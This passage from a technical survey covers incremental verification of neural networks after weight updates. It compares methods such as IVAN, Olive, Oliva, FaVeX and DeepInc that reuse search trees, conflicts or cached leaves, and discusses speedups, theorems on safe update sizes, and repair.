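| image classifier | 74.77 | 24.26 | 7.79 |

The full combination was about 27 times faster than verification from scratch on the motion network and about 10 times faster on the image classifier. When only the last layer changed, adding the previous layer's stored bounds cut the time to 0.12 seconds, a speedup of about 94 times.

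Keeping the old branches made verification about three times faster, more than the twofold limit for plain reuse in IVAN. That limit assumes that choosing splits takes no time and that both runs do the same further splitting. Neither assumption has to hold here, because the verifier normally checks the old branches without splitting them again.

These speedups are for incomplete proofs. Wei and Liu measure coverage as the share of random points in the input region that fall in a proved branch. For the motion network, coverage was 93.70% from scratch and 93.14% with the interval network. About 6–7% of the region was left unproved in both cases and could contain a counterexample. A complete verifier would have to keep splitting those branches, and the measured times do not include that work.

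The interval network also depends on the weights changing slowly. When Wei and Liu made each update up to five times as large, its advantage shrank because the intervals had to be wider. Reusing the branches remained about as effective as before. Wei and Liu had divided the input region based only on its shape, so the branches did not depend on the network.

### Reusing conflicts on a fixed network

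*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* shows when a conflict carries over from one query to another on the same network. A conflict is a combination of ReLU signs that cannot occur in a counterexample. The method runs inside Marabou.

A query consists of an input region and a set of bad outputs, and the verifier looks for an input in the region that produces a bad output. One query refines another if both concern the same network and the first query's input region and set of bad outputs are contained in those of the second. For instance, splitting a query's input region in half produces two refinements.

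Conflicts remain valid under refinement. Any input that satisfies the new query also satisfies the old one, and it has the same signs in both because the network is the same. So if no input satisfies the old query with a given combination of signs, no input satisfies the new query with that combination either.

During the search, Marabou passes the inherited conflicts to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. At each node, the verifier first computes bounds and then gives the solver all the signs fixed so far. If these include every sign in a conflict, the verifier closes the node. If they match all but one of a conflict's signs, the remaining ReLU must have the opposite sign, which saves a split. For example, if p ≥ 0, q < 0 and r ≥ 0 conflict, and a node already assumes p ≥ 0 and q < 0, then r must be negative.

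Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

The verifier uses binary search to look for an image's robustness radius, the largest change that leaves its class the same. Each query tests one radius and inherits conflicts only from queries with larger radii, since only their input regions contain its own. On 1,000 MNIST images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35×. The number of images solved before the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

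If a query takes too long, the verifier halves the input region, and both halves inherit the conflicts found so far. The queries came from a procedure that trains a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. For the 491 of 680 queries that needed at least one split, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92, the highest in the paper. The others finished within five seconds each, and including them would reduce the speedup only to about 1.88.

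To explain a classification, the verifier looks for a small set of pixels that determines the class of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could use. For those images, reusing the conflicts reduced the average explanation only slightly within the same time budget, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, though the explanations became smaller sooner.

The spacecraft task also shows a limit of this kind of reuse. The certificate is a neural network, and the procedure retrains it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Conflicts learned from a query can be reused on the halves of its input region, but under the definition of refinement they could not be reused on the retrained network.

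### Why conflicts fail after a weight update

The soundness argument breaks because it relies on the same input having the same signs in both queries. For example, suppose a network has a single input x between 0 and 1, and two of its ReLUs have inputs x − 0.6 and 0.5 − x. The first is nonnegative only if x is at least 0.6, and the second only if x is at most 0.5, so they cannot both be nonnegative. The verifier records this as a conflict.

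Now an update changes 0.6 to 0.45. Every x between 0.45 and 0.5 makes both inputs nonnegative, so the conflict no longer holds. A verifier that still relied on it would skip these values of x, and if the only counterexample were at x = 0.47, it would wrongly report that the property holds.

A smaller update would have left the conflict intact. In the original network, the two ReLU inputs always sum to −0.1, so after an update they still cannot both be nonnegative if their combined shift is less than 0.1. Changing 0.6 to 0.55 shifts the sum by 0.05, so the conflict still holds. Changing it to 0.45 shifts the sum by 0.15, which exceeds that limit.

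A verifier could in principle store this margin with each conflict and compare it with the limits eᵢ from the widening formula. Elsaleh and colleagues store only the signs, because they never change the weights. For conflicts among neurons in deep layers, this check would have the same problem as widened bounds, because the possible shift grows with every layer.

The other option is to prove each old conflict again with the new weights. In this method, that amounts to reusing the tree. The verifier records the full list of splits on the branch whenever it closes a leaf, and Elsaleh and colleagues do not try to shorten these lists, so rechecking the conflicts would mean rechecking the old leaves.

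Conflicts could also guide branching. As future work, Elsaleh and colleagues suggest this use, for example splitting first on the ReLUs that occur in many conflicts. It would be sound for new weights too, since a poor choice of split can only slow the search.

### Caching leaves between queries

Even with fixed weights, stored splits apply to more queries than stored conflicts do. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a tool that also finds the pixels responsible for a classification. Each query to the verifier checks whether changing certain pixels can alter the class. If it cannot, the next query allows changes to those pixels and at least one more, so the input region grows.

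Learned conflicts can become invalid when the input region grows. If x is at most 1, a ReLU's input x − 1.2 is never positive, but it can be positive once x can reach 1.5. Cheng and Yan report the same problem with cuts, the extra constraints that a MILP solver derives to speed up its search.

FaVeX therefore stores the leaves of the last search tree and starts the next query from them, a simplified version of IVAN's approach. It saves only the splits that lead to each leaf. For every new query, it recomputes the neuron bounds at the root and then applies the stored splits. If a query ends with a counterexample, FaVeX saves the unfinished leaves too. If a query times out, FaVeX either returns to the leaves from the query before it or starts from scratch.

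De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of this caching by adding it to a version of the tool without their other improvements. These are the average times in seconds per explanation:

| Network | Images | Without cached leaves | With cached leaves | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2 (100 ReLUs) | traffic signs | 476.55 | 275.47 | 1.73 |
| FC-50x2 (100 ReLUs) | CIFAR10 | 197.55 | 110.91 | 1.78 |
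| CNN-3 (about 25,000 ReLUs) | MNIST | 1026.67 | 1040.82 | 0.99 |
| CNN-3 (about 25,000 ReLUs) | CIFAR10 | 1367.25 | 1374.40 | 0.99 |
| CNN-7 (about 230,000 ReLUs) | MNIST | 9165.06 | 9116.13 | 1.01 |
| CNN-7 (about 230,000 ReLUs) | CIFAR10 | 8284.12 | 8231.01 | 1.01 |

The speedups on the small network are just under 2, the limit for plain reuse, which fits a method that neither prunes the tree nor changes the branching heuristic. On the larger networks, caching made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLUs, a split that helped with one query is unlikely to help with the next.

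Storing too many leaves can slow the search. When the cache exceeds a set size, FaVeX discards it and starts the next query from scratch. On CNN-3 with MNIST images, the complete tool took 613 seconds per explanation with a limit of 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit.

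## Searching the old tree for counterexamples first

The order in which a verifier visits leaves matters mainly when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. A good order can then reduce hundreds of analyzer calls to one, whereas a proof requires closing every leaf regardless of order. Olive uses the old tree to estimate which leaves are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. Unlike DeepInc's order, Olive's also ranks the leaves of an old proof, which is useful when an update breaks a property that used to hold.

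### Counterexample potentiality

Zhang and colleagues rank the nodes of the old tree by depth, meaning the number of splits above a node, and by the analyzer's lower bound at the node. Both numbers come from the original run, so the bound was computed with the old weights. Node B has a higher counterexample potentiality than node A if B is at least as deep as A, B's bound is no higher than A's, and the two nodes differ in depth or bound.

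The bound is easier to justify than depth. Every leaf of an old proof has a bound of zero or more. If the bound is near zero, the analyzer only just proved the leaf, so a small change in the weights could produce a violation there. As for depth, a deeper subproblem has fewer triangle relaxations left, so a counterexample that the analyzer reports there is more likely to be real. A deep leaf also covers part of the input region that the analyzer could prove only after many splits.

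Depth and bound can rank two leaves in opposite orders. If one leaf has depth 6 and bound 0.4 and another has depth 9 and bound 0.7, neither ranks above the other. The definition therefore gives only a partial order, which Olive's two variants complete in different ways.

The order affects only the running time, because Olive still runs the analyzer on every old leaf with the new weights before it reports a proof. In the published pseudocode, however, the original run adds a node to the tree only after analyzing it. If that run stops at a counterexample, the sibling of the last node may be missing from the tree, in which case the stored leaves do not cover the whole region. An implementation can avoid this by recording both children whenever it makes a split.

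### The greedy variant

The greedy variant ranks by depth first and uses the bound only to break ties. It works as follows:

1. Put every old leaf on the list, with its depth and its old bound.
2. Take the deepest subproblem on the list. If several are equally deep, take the one with the lowest bound.
3. If it is an old leaf, run the analyzer on it with the new weights. Stop if this yields a real counterexample, and drop the leaf if the analyzer proves it.
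4. If the subproblem is still open, split it and run the analyzer on both children. Stop at a real counterexample; otherwise put each unproved child on the list with its new bound.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds.

The children in step 4 are always deeper than everything else on the list, because their parent was the deepest item. The greedy variant therefore finishes all the work below one old leaf before it starts on the next, so the old bounds matter only for choosing between old leaves at the same depth.

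The greedy variant is risky when the old tree is misleading. The first leaf may contain no counterexample but need a hundred new splits to verify, and the variant makes all of them before it checks a second leaf.

### The balanced variant

The balanced variant treats the choice of leaf as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and machines that might turn out better. Here each old leaf is a machine, and a play means analyzing the leaf or splitting a subproblem below it. An open subproblem has the reward

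reward = σ · depth/K + (1 − σ) · LB/LB_min

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, LB is the subproblem's lower bound under the new weights, and LB_min is the lowest bound in the old tree. Both bounds are negative, so a worse bound gives a higher reward. A real counterexample has a reward of +∞ and a proved subproblem has −∞. After a split, the parent takes the higher of its children's rewards, and this value passes up to the old leaf.

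In each round the verifier does one of two things:

- **Open a new leaf.** If the number of leaves opened so far is at most C · n^α, where n is the number of nodes analyzed so far, the verifier takes the next old leaf in the greedy order and analyzes it.
- **Continue below an opened leaf.** Otherwise, it picks the opened leaf with the highest value of reward + c · √(2 ln n / m), where m is the number of nodes analyzed at or below that leaf. It walks down from there, choosing between children by the same kind of score, until it reaches a subproblem without children. It splits this one and analyzes both halves.

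The square-root term is largest for leaves that have received few analyzer calls, so the verifier keeps returning to them. Zhang and colleagues set α = 0.5, C = 1.2, σ = 0.5 and c = 0.2. With these values, the number of opened leaves grows with the square root of the number of calls, and the verifier opens its tenth leaf only after analyzing 57 nodes.

Depth hardly affects the reward in a real network. With 512 ReLUs and σ = 0.5, ten extra splits add about 0.01, while the bound can add up to about 0.5. So the greedy variant puts depth first, and the balanced variant, once it has opened a leaf, relies almost entirely on the bounds.

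The pseudocode is also incomplete for properties that hold. If the analyzer has proved every opened leaf and the rule doesn't yet allow opening another, the verifier would have to split a proved leaf. Zhang and colleagues write that the search ignores proved leaves, so their program presumably opens another leaf instead.

### A small tree by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate both variants on a network with four ReLUs, r₁ to r₄, and two inputs between 0 and 1. The property to verify is that the output plus 2.5 is never negative. The old proof splits on r₁ and then on r₄ in both halves, which gives four leaves. The notation r₁ ≥ 0 means that the input of r₁ is at least zero.

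| Old leaf | Depth | Old bound |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ ≥ 0, r₄ < 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| r₁ ≥ 0, r₄ ≥ 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| r₁ < 0, r₄ ≥ 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| r₁ < 0, r₄ < 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

All four leaves have the same depth, so the old bounds determine their order. After a first update, the leaf at the top of the table contains a real counterexample, and the greedy variant finds it on its first call. IVAN needs three calls, and a search from scratch needs six.

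A second update puts the counterexample in the second leaf instead. The analyzer can't prove the first leaf immediately either, and this misleads the greedy variant:

| Call | Greedy | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first leaf: −0.2, spurious | first leaf: −0.2, spurious |
| 2 | one half of the first leaf: 2.5, proved | second leaf: −2, spurious |
| 3 | other half: 2.5, proved | one half of the second leaf: 2.5, proved |
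| 4 | second leaf: −2, spurious | other half: −0.6, real counterexample |
| 5 | one half of the second leaf: 2.5, proved | |
| 6 | other half: −0.6, real counterexample | |

The formulas above, with the default settings, reproduce the balanced run. The lowest bound in the old tree is −1.9, so after the first call the first leaf has a reward of 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 0.2/1.9, or about 0.30. One leaf is open and the limit is 1.2 × √1 = 1.2, so the verifier may open another. The second leaf's bound of −2 gives it a reward of about 0.78. Two leaves are now open and the limit is 1.2 × √2, or about 1.7, so the verifier must continue with one of them. The square-root term adds about 0.24 to each reward, giving scores of about 0.54 for the first leaf and 1.01 for the second. The verifier therefore splits the second leaf and finds the counterexample.

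The greedy variant wastes only two calls here because the first leaf needs only one split. In a larger tree, it would waste as many calls as it takes to prove everything below the wrong leaf.

### Results on 1,445 problems

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on five image classifiers, two for MNIST and three for CIFAR10, and updated each in three ways. For the MNIST networks, they quantized the weights to 8-bit integers, pruned 7% of them, or pruned 12%. For the CIFAR10 networks, they pruned 0.1%, 1% or 3% of the weights. This gave 15 updated networks and 1,445 local robustness problems. They chose the size of each input region so that the original proof attempt produced a substantial tree, usually with 100 to 500 nodes, which favors incremental methods.

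The baselines were ordinary branch and bound, Marabou, α,β-CROWN and IVAN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Olive used the same analyzer and branching heuristic as ordinary branch and bound. These are the average speedups over the latter:

| Network | Update | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-L2 (512 neurons) | int8 | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.51 |
| | prune 7% | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
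| | prune 12% | 2.31 | 34.89 | 35.98 |
| MNIST-L4 (1,024 neurons) | int8 | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| | prune 7% | 1.59 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| | prune 12% | 2.92 | 14.74 | 14.99 |
| OVAL21-BASE (4,582 neurons) | prune 0.1% | 1.74 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| | prune 1% | 1.79 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| | prune 3% | 1.77 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| OVAL21-DEEP (6,756 neurons) | prune 0.1% | 1.91 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| | prune 1% | 1.92 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
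| | prune 3% | 1.88 | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| OVAL21-WIDE (6,244 neurons) | prune 0.1% | 1.98 | 5.82 | 5.98 |
| | prune 1% | 1.74 | 7.51 | 7.34 |
| | prune 3% | 1.88 | 2.79 | 2.78 |

Both variants of Olive beat IVAN in 14 of the 15 cases. The median speedup is 1.88 for IVAN and about 2.8 for either variant. These medians better reflect the typical gain than the highest speedup, 35. The last row should probably be excluded. Its figures for IVAN and both variants are identical to those for OVAL21-DEEP with the same pruning, so at least one of the two rows is likely a copying error.

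IVAN solved 105 problems on which ordinary branch and bound timed out, compared with 78 for Olive's greedy variant and 85 for its balanced one. Of those 85, 23 came from a single case, MNIST-L4 with 12% pruning. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this. For a developer who cares more about settling as many properties as possible than about average speed, the results in this table are not a reason to choose Olive.

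### Violated and certified properties

The averages above include both violated and certified properties. Zhang and colleagues show Olive's speedup over IVAN separately for each group in box plots, but don't give the medians. The speedups are well above 1 on violated properties for all five original networks, but mostly cluster around 1 on certified ones. In 13 of the 15 cases, Olive was more than ten times faster than IVAN on at least one problem, and the largest speedup was over 400-fold, on MNIST-L2 with int8 quantization. Many of the problems with large speedups take more than ten minutes.

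If both methods start from the same leaves, they should take equal time on certified properties. The heuristic bases each split only on the subproblem being split, so visiting the subproblems in a different order produces the same final tree.

But the full version of IVAN prunes the old tree first, so it starts from different leaves than Olive, which keeps the whole tree. IVAN should therefore often be faster on proofs. Zhang and colleagues explain the tie by saying that both methods must visit all the leaves of the old tree, which is true only of plain reuse. IVAN's speedups on the nine CIFAR10 cases are also all between 1.74 and 1.98, just below plain reuse's limit of 2. I suspect the baseline was plain reuse or something close to it, in which case the tie doesn't show how Olive compares with IVAN's full algorithm on properties that hold.

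The two variants of Olive performed about equally well on both kinds of property. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these updates were too small for the old tree to mislead the greedy variant often. The balanced variant did better on a group of OVAL21-BASE problems, but this barely changed the averages.

They also tried ten settings of the balanced variant on 375 of the problems. All ten beat IVAN, with speedups from 5.33 to 7.67. They report that the best setting uses only the bound in the reward and the worst uses only the depth. However, the σ values they list for these two settings mean the opposite in their formula, so it is unclear whether the bound or the depth is more useful.

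### Ordering a search from scratch

The reward formula does not require an old tree. In July 2025, most of the same group published Oliva, a verifier that uses nearly the same formula to order the subproblems of a from-scratch search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* calls the formula's value a subproblem's suspiciousness. Oliva takes all its bounds from the network it is verifying.

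The ordinary verifier in these experiments takes subproblems in the order it created them, so it searches the tree level by level. Oliva instead starts each round at the root, walks down to an open subproblem and splits it. Each node stores the highest suspiciousness found below it, so always moving to the child with the higher value leads to the most suspicious open subproblem in the tree.

That is Oliva's greedy variant. The other variant is based on simulated annealing, an optimization method that starts with many random moves and gradually makes fewer. At each node on the way down, the verifier picks either child with equal chance with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the difference in their suspiciousness, and otherwise takes the more suspicious child. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round. With a difference of 0.2, the verifier takes the less suspicious child about 40% of the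 time at first and less than 1% of the time after 300 rounds.

The experiments covered 690 local robustness problems on the same five types of network, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table shows the greedy variant's speedups over ordinary branch and bound, next to the range of averages for Olive's greedy variant from the previous table (without the doubtful last row):

| Network | Oliva, median | Oliva, mean | Olive, averages |
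|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-L2 | 1.04 | 2.49 | 1.75 to 34.89 |
| MNIST-L4 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 2.15 to 14.74 |
| OVAL21-BASE | 6.93 | 13.73 | 2.31 to 2.56 |
| OVAL21-DEEP | 2.80 | 5.37 | 2.79 to 3.19 |
| OVAL21-WIDE | 2.95 | 7.48 | 5.82 to 7.51 |

On OVAL21-BASE, Oliva solved 154 of 173 problems, while ordinary branch and bound solved 42. The gains again came from violated properties. On certified properties, Oliva was about as fast as the baseline.

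ABONN, an earlier from-scratch verifier, uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Olive's balanced variant does when it searches below a leaf. On 34 violated problems, the annealing variant found counterexamples in several cases where ABONN had timed out, though sometimes only after several runs with different random choices. So both of Olive's strategies have counterparts that work without an old tree.

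### How much of the gain needs the old tree

On the CIFAR10 networks, ordering alone produced mean speedups at least as large as Olive's, but on the MNIST networks Olive's mean speedups were mostly larger, in two cases by a wide margin. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different problems and computers. Oliva's largest speedups also come mainly from problems on which the baseline ran out of time. On violated problems that both verifiers solved, its median speedup was about 2.5 for OVAL21-BASE and 3 for OVAL21-DEEP.

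When a property holds, search order does not help, so any speedup over a fresh search must come from skipping the old internal nodes, which requires the old tree.

An idealized example shows how each part could help when a property is violated. Suppose the old proof has 150 leaves in a nearly balanced tree, a fresh run would make the same splits, and after the update only one leaf, at depth 8, contains a counterexample.

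| Search | Analyzer calls |
|---|---|
| from scratch, level by level | more than 250 |
| old leaves in random order | about 75 on average |
| from scratch, perfectly ordered | 17 |
| old leaves, perfectly ordered | 1 |

The third search needs 17 calls, one at the root and two at each of the eight levels below it. Ordering alone therefore saves more than 90% of the calls. Reusing the old tree also skips the descent from the root, which saves little time in absolute terms but makes the search 17 times faster.

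In practice, both methods rank subproblems far from perfectly, and they use different information to do it. Olive can rank the old leaves by depth and bound before its first call, but both values come from verifying the network with its old weights. A search from scratch computes bounds for the updated network, though it has to make calls before it can rank anything. The old bounds are probably close enough after a small update, but the fresh ones should work better after a larger one.

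No published experiment separates the two effects. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* treats incremental verification as a separate problem and does not test Oliva against Olive. *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification*, a 2025 tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE, presents the same order as useful in both settings. Running both tools on the same updated networks would show how much the old tree adds. A simpler test would give Olive the old leaves in random order. If it still found counterexamples almost as fast, the old depths and bounds contribute little.

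## Which weight updates have been tested, and how gains shrink with their size

Every method that reuses an old run assumes that the update is small. For most kinds of update, only experiments can show how small it has to be. The exception is updates that change only the last layer's weights, for which a theorem by Ugare and colleagues gives a limit below which plain reuse of the old tree is certain to work.

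### A guarantee for the last layer

The limit, from Theorem 4 of the IVAN paper, is

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

- **E** is the matrix of changes to the last layer's weights. ‖E‖ is its Frobenius norm: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- **LB** is the lowest bound on CᵀY that the analyzer computed at any leaf of the old tree. In a completed proof it is the margin of the weakest leaf.
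- **‖C‖** is the length of the coefficient vector C. For the inequality that rules out a switch from 7 to 1, C contains one +1 and one −1, so its length is √2, or about 1.41.
- **η** is the greatest length that the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer can have, according to the analyzer, at any leaf.

Below this limit, the analyzer can prove the property on the updated network with the old tree if and only if it proved every leaf of that tree on the original network.

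To prove this, let x be the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer. The update does not change the earlier layers, so the analyzer allows the same vectors x as before. For each x, the network's output shifts by Ex, which has length at most ‖E‖ · η. The value of CᵀY then shifts by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η, which is no more than |LB|, so a positive bound cannot fall below zero.

Ugare and colleagues also allow for a ReLU after the last layer, which complicates the proof because the changed weights then affect a relaxation. They assume that the analyzer uses a quadrilateral relaxation, which replaces the sloping upper edge of the triangle with the horizontal line d ≤ u, but their experiments use the triangle. The difference matters little for a classifier without a ReLU on its outputs, since the short argument then works for either shape.

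On the toy network from earlier sections, the limit is exact. The output is y = −a − b and the property is y + 5 ≥ 0. The lowest leaf bound on y is −4, so the margin is 1. C is 1, and the vector (a, b) has length at most 4 at every leaf, so the limit is 1/4. If an update changes the weight on a from −1 to −1.25, the minimum of y falls to exactly −5, and any further decrease in that weight breaks the property.

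The guarantee that reuse is nearly twice as fast as a fresh search has a stricter condition, because the fresh search must also fail at all the old internal nodes. Ugare and colleagues therefore take the smallest value of |LB|/η over every tree the original run passed through, starting with the single root. On the toy network, this lowers the limit from 0.25 to about 0.22. The earlier update that changed both output weights to −0.8 has norm 0.28, above both limits. The old leaves still verified, but a fresh search needed only one call, so reuse was slower.

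### How small the limit is in practice

Suppose the weakest leaf in a digit classifier's search tree has a margin of 0.6, ‖C‖ is 1.41 and η is 10. The limit on the norm of the weight update is then 0.6/14.1, or about 0.042. If the last layer connects 256 neurons to ten outputs, it has 2,560 weights, and an update spread evenly across them can change each by about 0.0008.

Ordinary training can exceed this limit quickly. Adam, a widely used training method, moves almost every weight by about the learning rate in its first step, so a single step at its usual default rate of 0.001 would break the limit. At a rate of 0.00001, which is more typical of careful fine-tuning, it would take about 80 steps in the same direction.

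The limit also shrinks in proportion to the margin. A leaf with a margin of 0.006 would reduce the limit to 0.000008 per weight, and large trees often contain such leaves. The theorem therefore allows the largest weight changes for easy properties, which benefit least from reuse.

However, the theorem assumes the worst case, in which all the changes push the output in the same direction. Rounding errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If each of the 2,560 weights moved by 0.0008 with a random sign, the gap between two scores would typically shift by about 0.012 at any one input, or 2% of the margin in the example. Reuse can therefore succeed on updates well above the limit, but finding out how far above requires an experiment.

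### Random changes of 2%, 5% and 10%

Ugare and colleagues tested this by randomly perturbing every weight in their five image classifiers. They used perturbations of 2%, 5% and 10%, and verified 100 properties for each combination of network and size. These are the average speedups of the full version of IVAN over the same baseline as in their quantization experiments:

| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
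|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-MNIST | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| CONV-MNIST | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CONV-CIFAR | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CONV-CIFAR-WIDE | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean | 1.51 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

With 2% weight updates, IVAN is faster than a fresh search on every network. At 5%, it has almost no advantage on the three CIFAR10 networks. At 10%, it is still faster only on CONV-CIFAR-DEEP, and the difference is negligible.

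The networks respond very differently. CONV-MNIST has the highest speedup at 2% and the lowest at 5%, where IVAN takes about 1.75 times as long as the baseline. FCN-MNIST's speedup barely falls between 2% and 5%, then drops below 1. Ugare and colleagues do not explain these differences. A few hard properties could cause them, as they did in the quantization results, so I wouldn't read a precise threshold for any one network from this table.

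### How reuse becomes slower than starting afresh

Ugare and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to splits that no longer suit the updated network. Counting analyzer calls shows when these splits make reuse slower than a fresh search.

As counted earlier, a reuse run makes one call for each inherited leaf and two for each added split. Reuse is slower when this total exceeds the number of nodes a fresh search would build.

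Suppose the old tree has 100 leaves and the verifier has to add 20 splits, which take 40 more calls, for a total of 140. If a fresh search would prove the property with a tree of 81 nodes, the speedup is 81/140, or 0.58, close to the worst results in the table.

In this example, the reuse run ends with 120 leaves and takes about as long as a fresh search that ends with 70. Reusing 100 leaves is slower than a fresh search that needs 50 or fewer, even if every inherited leaf verifies immediately.

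A larger update makes this more likely in two ways. It can make some old splits useless, so the fresh tree is smaller than the old one. It can also make a new split necessary across the whole region. A fresh search could make that split once, at the root, while a reuse run has to repeat it below every leaf that needs it. If all 100 leaves need it, the repeated splits take 200 extra calls.

IVAN's pruning helps with the first problem only if the useless splits were already useless on the original network. Its branching heuristic can make the second problem worse. With α = 0.25, the setting that worked best for reordering alone, the heuristic gives three quarters of the weight in each score to how the split performed last time. After a large update, the verifier may keep choosing poor splits below the old leaves as well.

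A developer can limit the lost time by running both searches in parallel and stopping when one finishes. This uses up to twice the computing power but takes only about as long as the faster search.

### Putting different updates on one scale

Ugare and colleagues call the random test a stress test. They argue that even a 2% perturbation of every weight changes the network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does, because those updates often affect specific layers unevenly. They give no measurements for this, and a rough estimate suggests it isn't true of 8-bit quantization.

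One way to compare updates is to divide the Frobenius norm of the change by that of the weights. The estimates below assume that the weights in a layer are normally distributed around zero, that the largest is five standard deviations from zero, and that pruning removes the smallest weights. They also assume that "2%" means a uniformly random change of up to 2% in either direction.

| Update | Estimated relative size |
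|---|---|
| quantization to int16 | 0.004% |
| pruning 1% of weights | 0.07% |
| pruning 3% | 0.4% |
| quantization to int8 | 1.1% |
| random change, up to 2% | 1.2% |
| pruning 7% | 1.3% |
| random change, up to 5% | 2.9% |
| pruning 12% | 3.0% |
| random change, up to 10% | 5.8% |

Quantizing to int8 changes the weights about as much as the 2% perturbation does, because the rounding error depends on the largest weight in the layer and can be a large fraction of a small weight. The error would be even greater in a layer with a few unusually large weights.

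IVAN's average speedup falls in this order, from about 2.9 for int16 and 1.64 for int8 to 1.51, 1.02 and 0.81 for the three random perturbations. The comparison is loose because the paper does not specify how the speedups in the random test were averaged, but it suggests that IVAN's advantage disappears when the relative change reaches about 3%.

However, speedups do not always shrink as updates get larger. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, both IVAN and Olive had larger speedups on MNIST networks after 12% pruning than after 7%, probably because heavier pruning breaks more properties, so more searches can end early at a counterexample.

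### DeepInc's test of different sizes

Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the update, with a different result. In one set of tests they multiplied every weight by a random factor within 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5% of 1. In another they changed only 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights, by up to 1%, 3% or 5%. They then measured how many of the old UNSAT leaves DeepInc could close again without a new Reluplex search:

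| Update | Share of old UNSAT leaves closed |
|---|---|
| all weights, up to 0.1% | 89.01% |
| all weights, up to 1% | 85.77% |
| all weights, up to 3% | 89.43% |
| all weights, up to 5% | 85.84% |
| some of the weights, all sizes together | 88.45% |

The share barely changes, although the largest update is 50 times the smallest. Yang and colleagues conclude that DeepInc keeps its advantage for updates of up to 5%.

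This does not contradict the IVAN results, because the two tests measure different things. IVAN's figures compare running times on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, while DeepInc's are shares of leaves on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. DeepInc also solves several linear programs at each leaf, so it may close leaves that IVAN's analyzer could not.

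A run can be slow even when it closes a high share of the old leaves immediately. If DeepInc closes 88 of 100 old leaves immediately and each of the other 12 needs 50 more steps, the run takes 100 + 600 = 700 steps. If a fresh search takes 300, the speedup is only 0.43. The fresh search might also have needed far fewer leaves, which the share doesn't measure.

The cases where DeepInc was slower than Marabou show the same problem, since most groups of these had nearly the usual share of closed leaves. The exception was the group in which all the weights changed by up to 3%, with a share of 66%.

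Yang and colleagues report only an overall speedup of about 2 for all the updates together, which could hide a decline as the changes grow from 0.1% to 5%. A separate speedup for each size would make the test easier to interpret. Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on collision-avoidance networks only with quantization. Running it on Yang and colleagues' networks with the same random changes would help separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

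### Which kinds of update the experiments cover

Developers rarely change weights at random. The table shows which realistic updates the three main papers tested and which they mention only as a reason to re-verify or leave for later:

| Update | IVAN | DeepInc | Olive |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantization | tested, int16 and int8 | not tested | tested, int8 |
| weight pruning | named only | not tested | tested, 0.1% to 12% |
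| random changes | tested, 2% to 10% | tested, 0.1% to 5% | not tested |
| repair | named only | used in a repair loop | not tested |
| fine-tuning | named only | not tested | not tested |
| change of architecture | excluded | future work | excluded |

**Quantization** has the best evidence, since two independent groups tested it on image classifiers. In IVAN's experiments, the verifier treats the rounded weights as real numbers and the rest of the computation as exact. Chips that run quantized networks often also round the numbers passed between layers, and a proof about the rounded weights does not cover that rounding.

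Only mild **pruning** has been tested. Setting a weight to zero keeps the architecture the same, so the old tree still applies. But developers who prune a network to save memory often remove half of its weights or more. Under the assumptions above, removing the smallest half gives a relative change of about 27%, nearly five times the largest random perturbation, at which IVAN was already slower than a fresh search. Developers also usually retrain a network after heavy pruning, which changes the remaining weights.

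### Repair with DeepInc in the loop

Repair means changing a network so that it satisfies a property it used to violate. Yang and colleagues also want the repaired network to keep its other properties, which they call multi-objective repair. Their random changes of up to 5% had not altered any verdict, so they reasoned that a repair within the same limit would probably leave other properties intact.

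They built their method on ART, an existing technique that trains a network until a quick analysis proves the property. ART measures how far the network might be from satisfying the property and uses gradient descent to reduce this number to zero. The modified version works as follows:

1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, as ART does.
2. Clamp each weight, so that it stays within 1%, 3% or 5% of its original value.
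3. When ART's measure falls below a small threshold, run DeepInc on the current network.
4. If DeepInc returns UNSAT, the property holds and the repair is complete.

The threshold is needed because many runs never reached zero with the clamp in place. DeepInc can prove properties that ART's faster analysis cannot, so training can stop earlier.

Yang and colleagues tested this on five collision-avoidance networks that violated one safety property. They also checked three other safety properties and ten local robustness properties on each network. For comparison, they used plain ART and two other repair tools: CARE, which looks for the neurons responsible for a fault, and PRDNN, which calculates a repair with a linear program. The totals below count a timeout as a failure:

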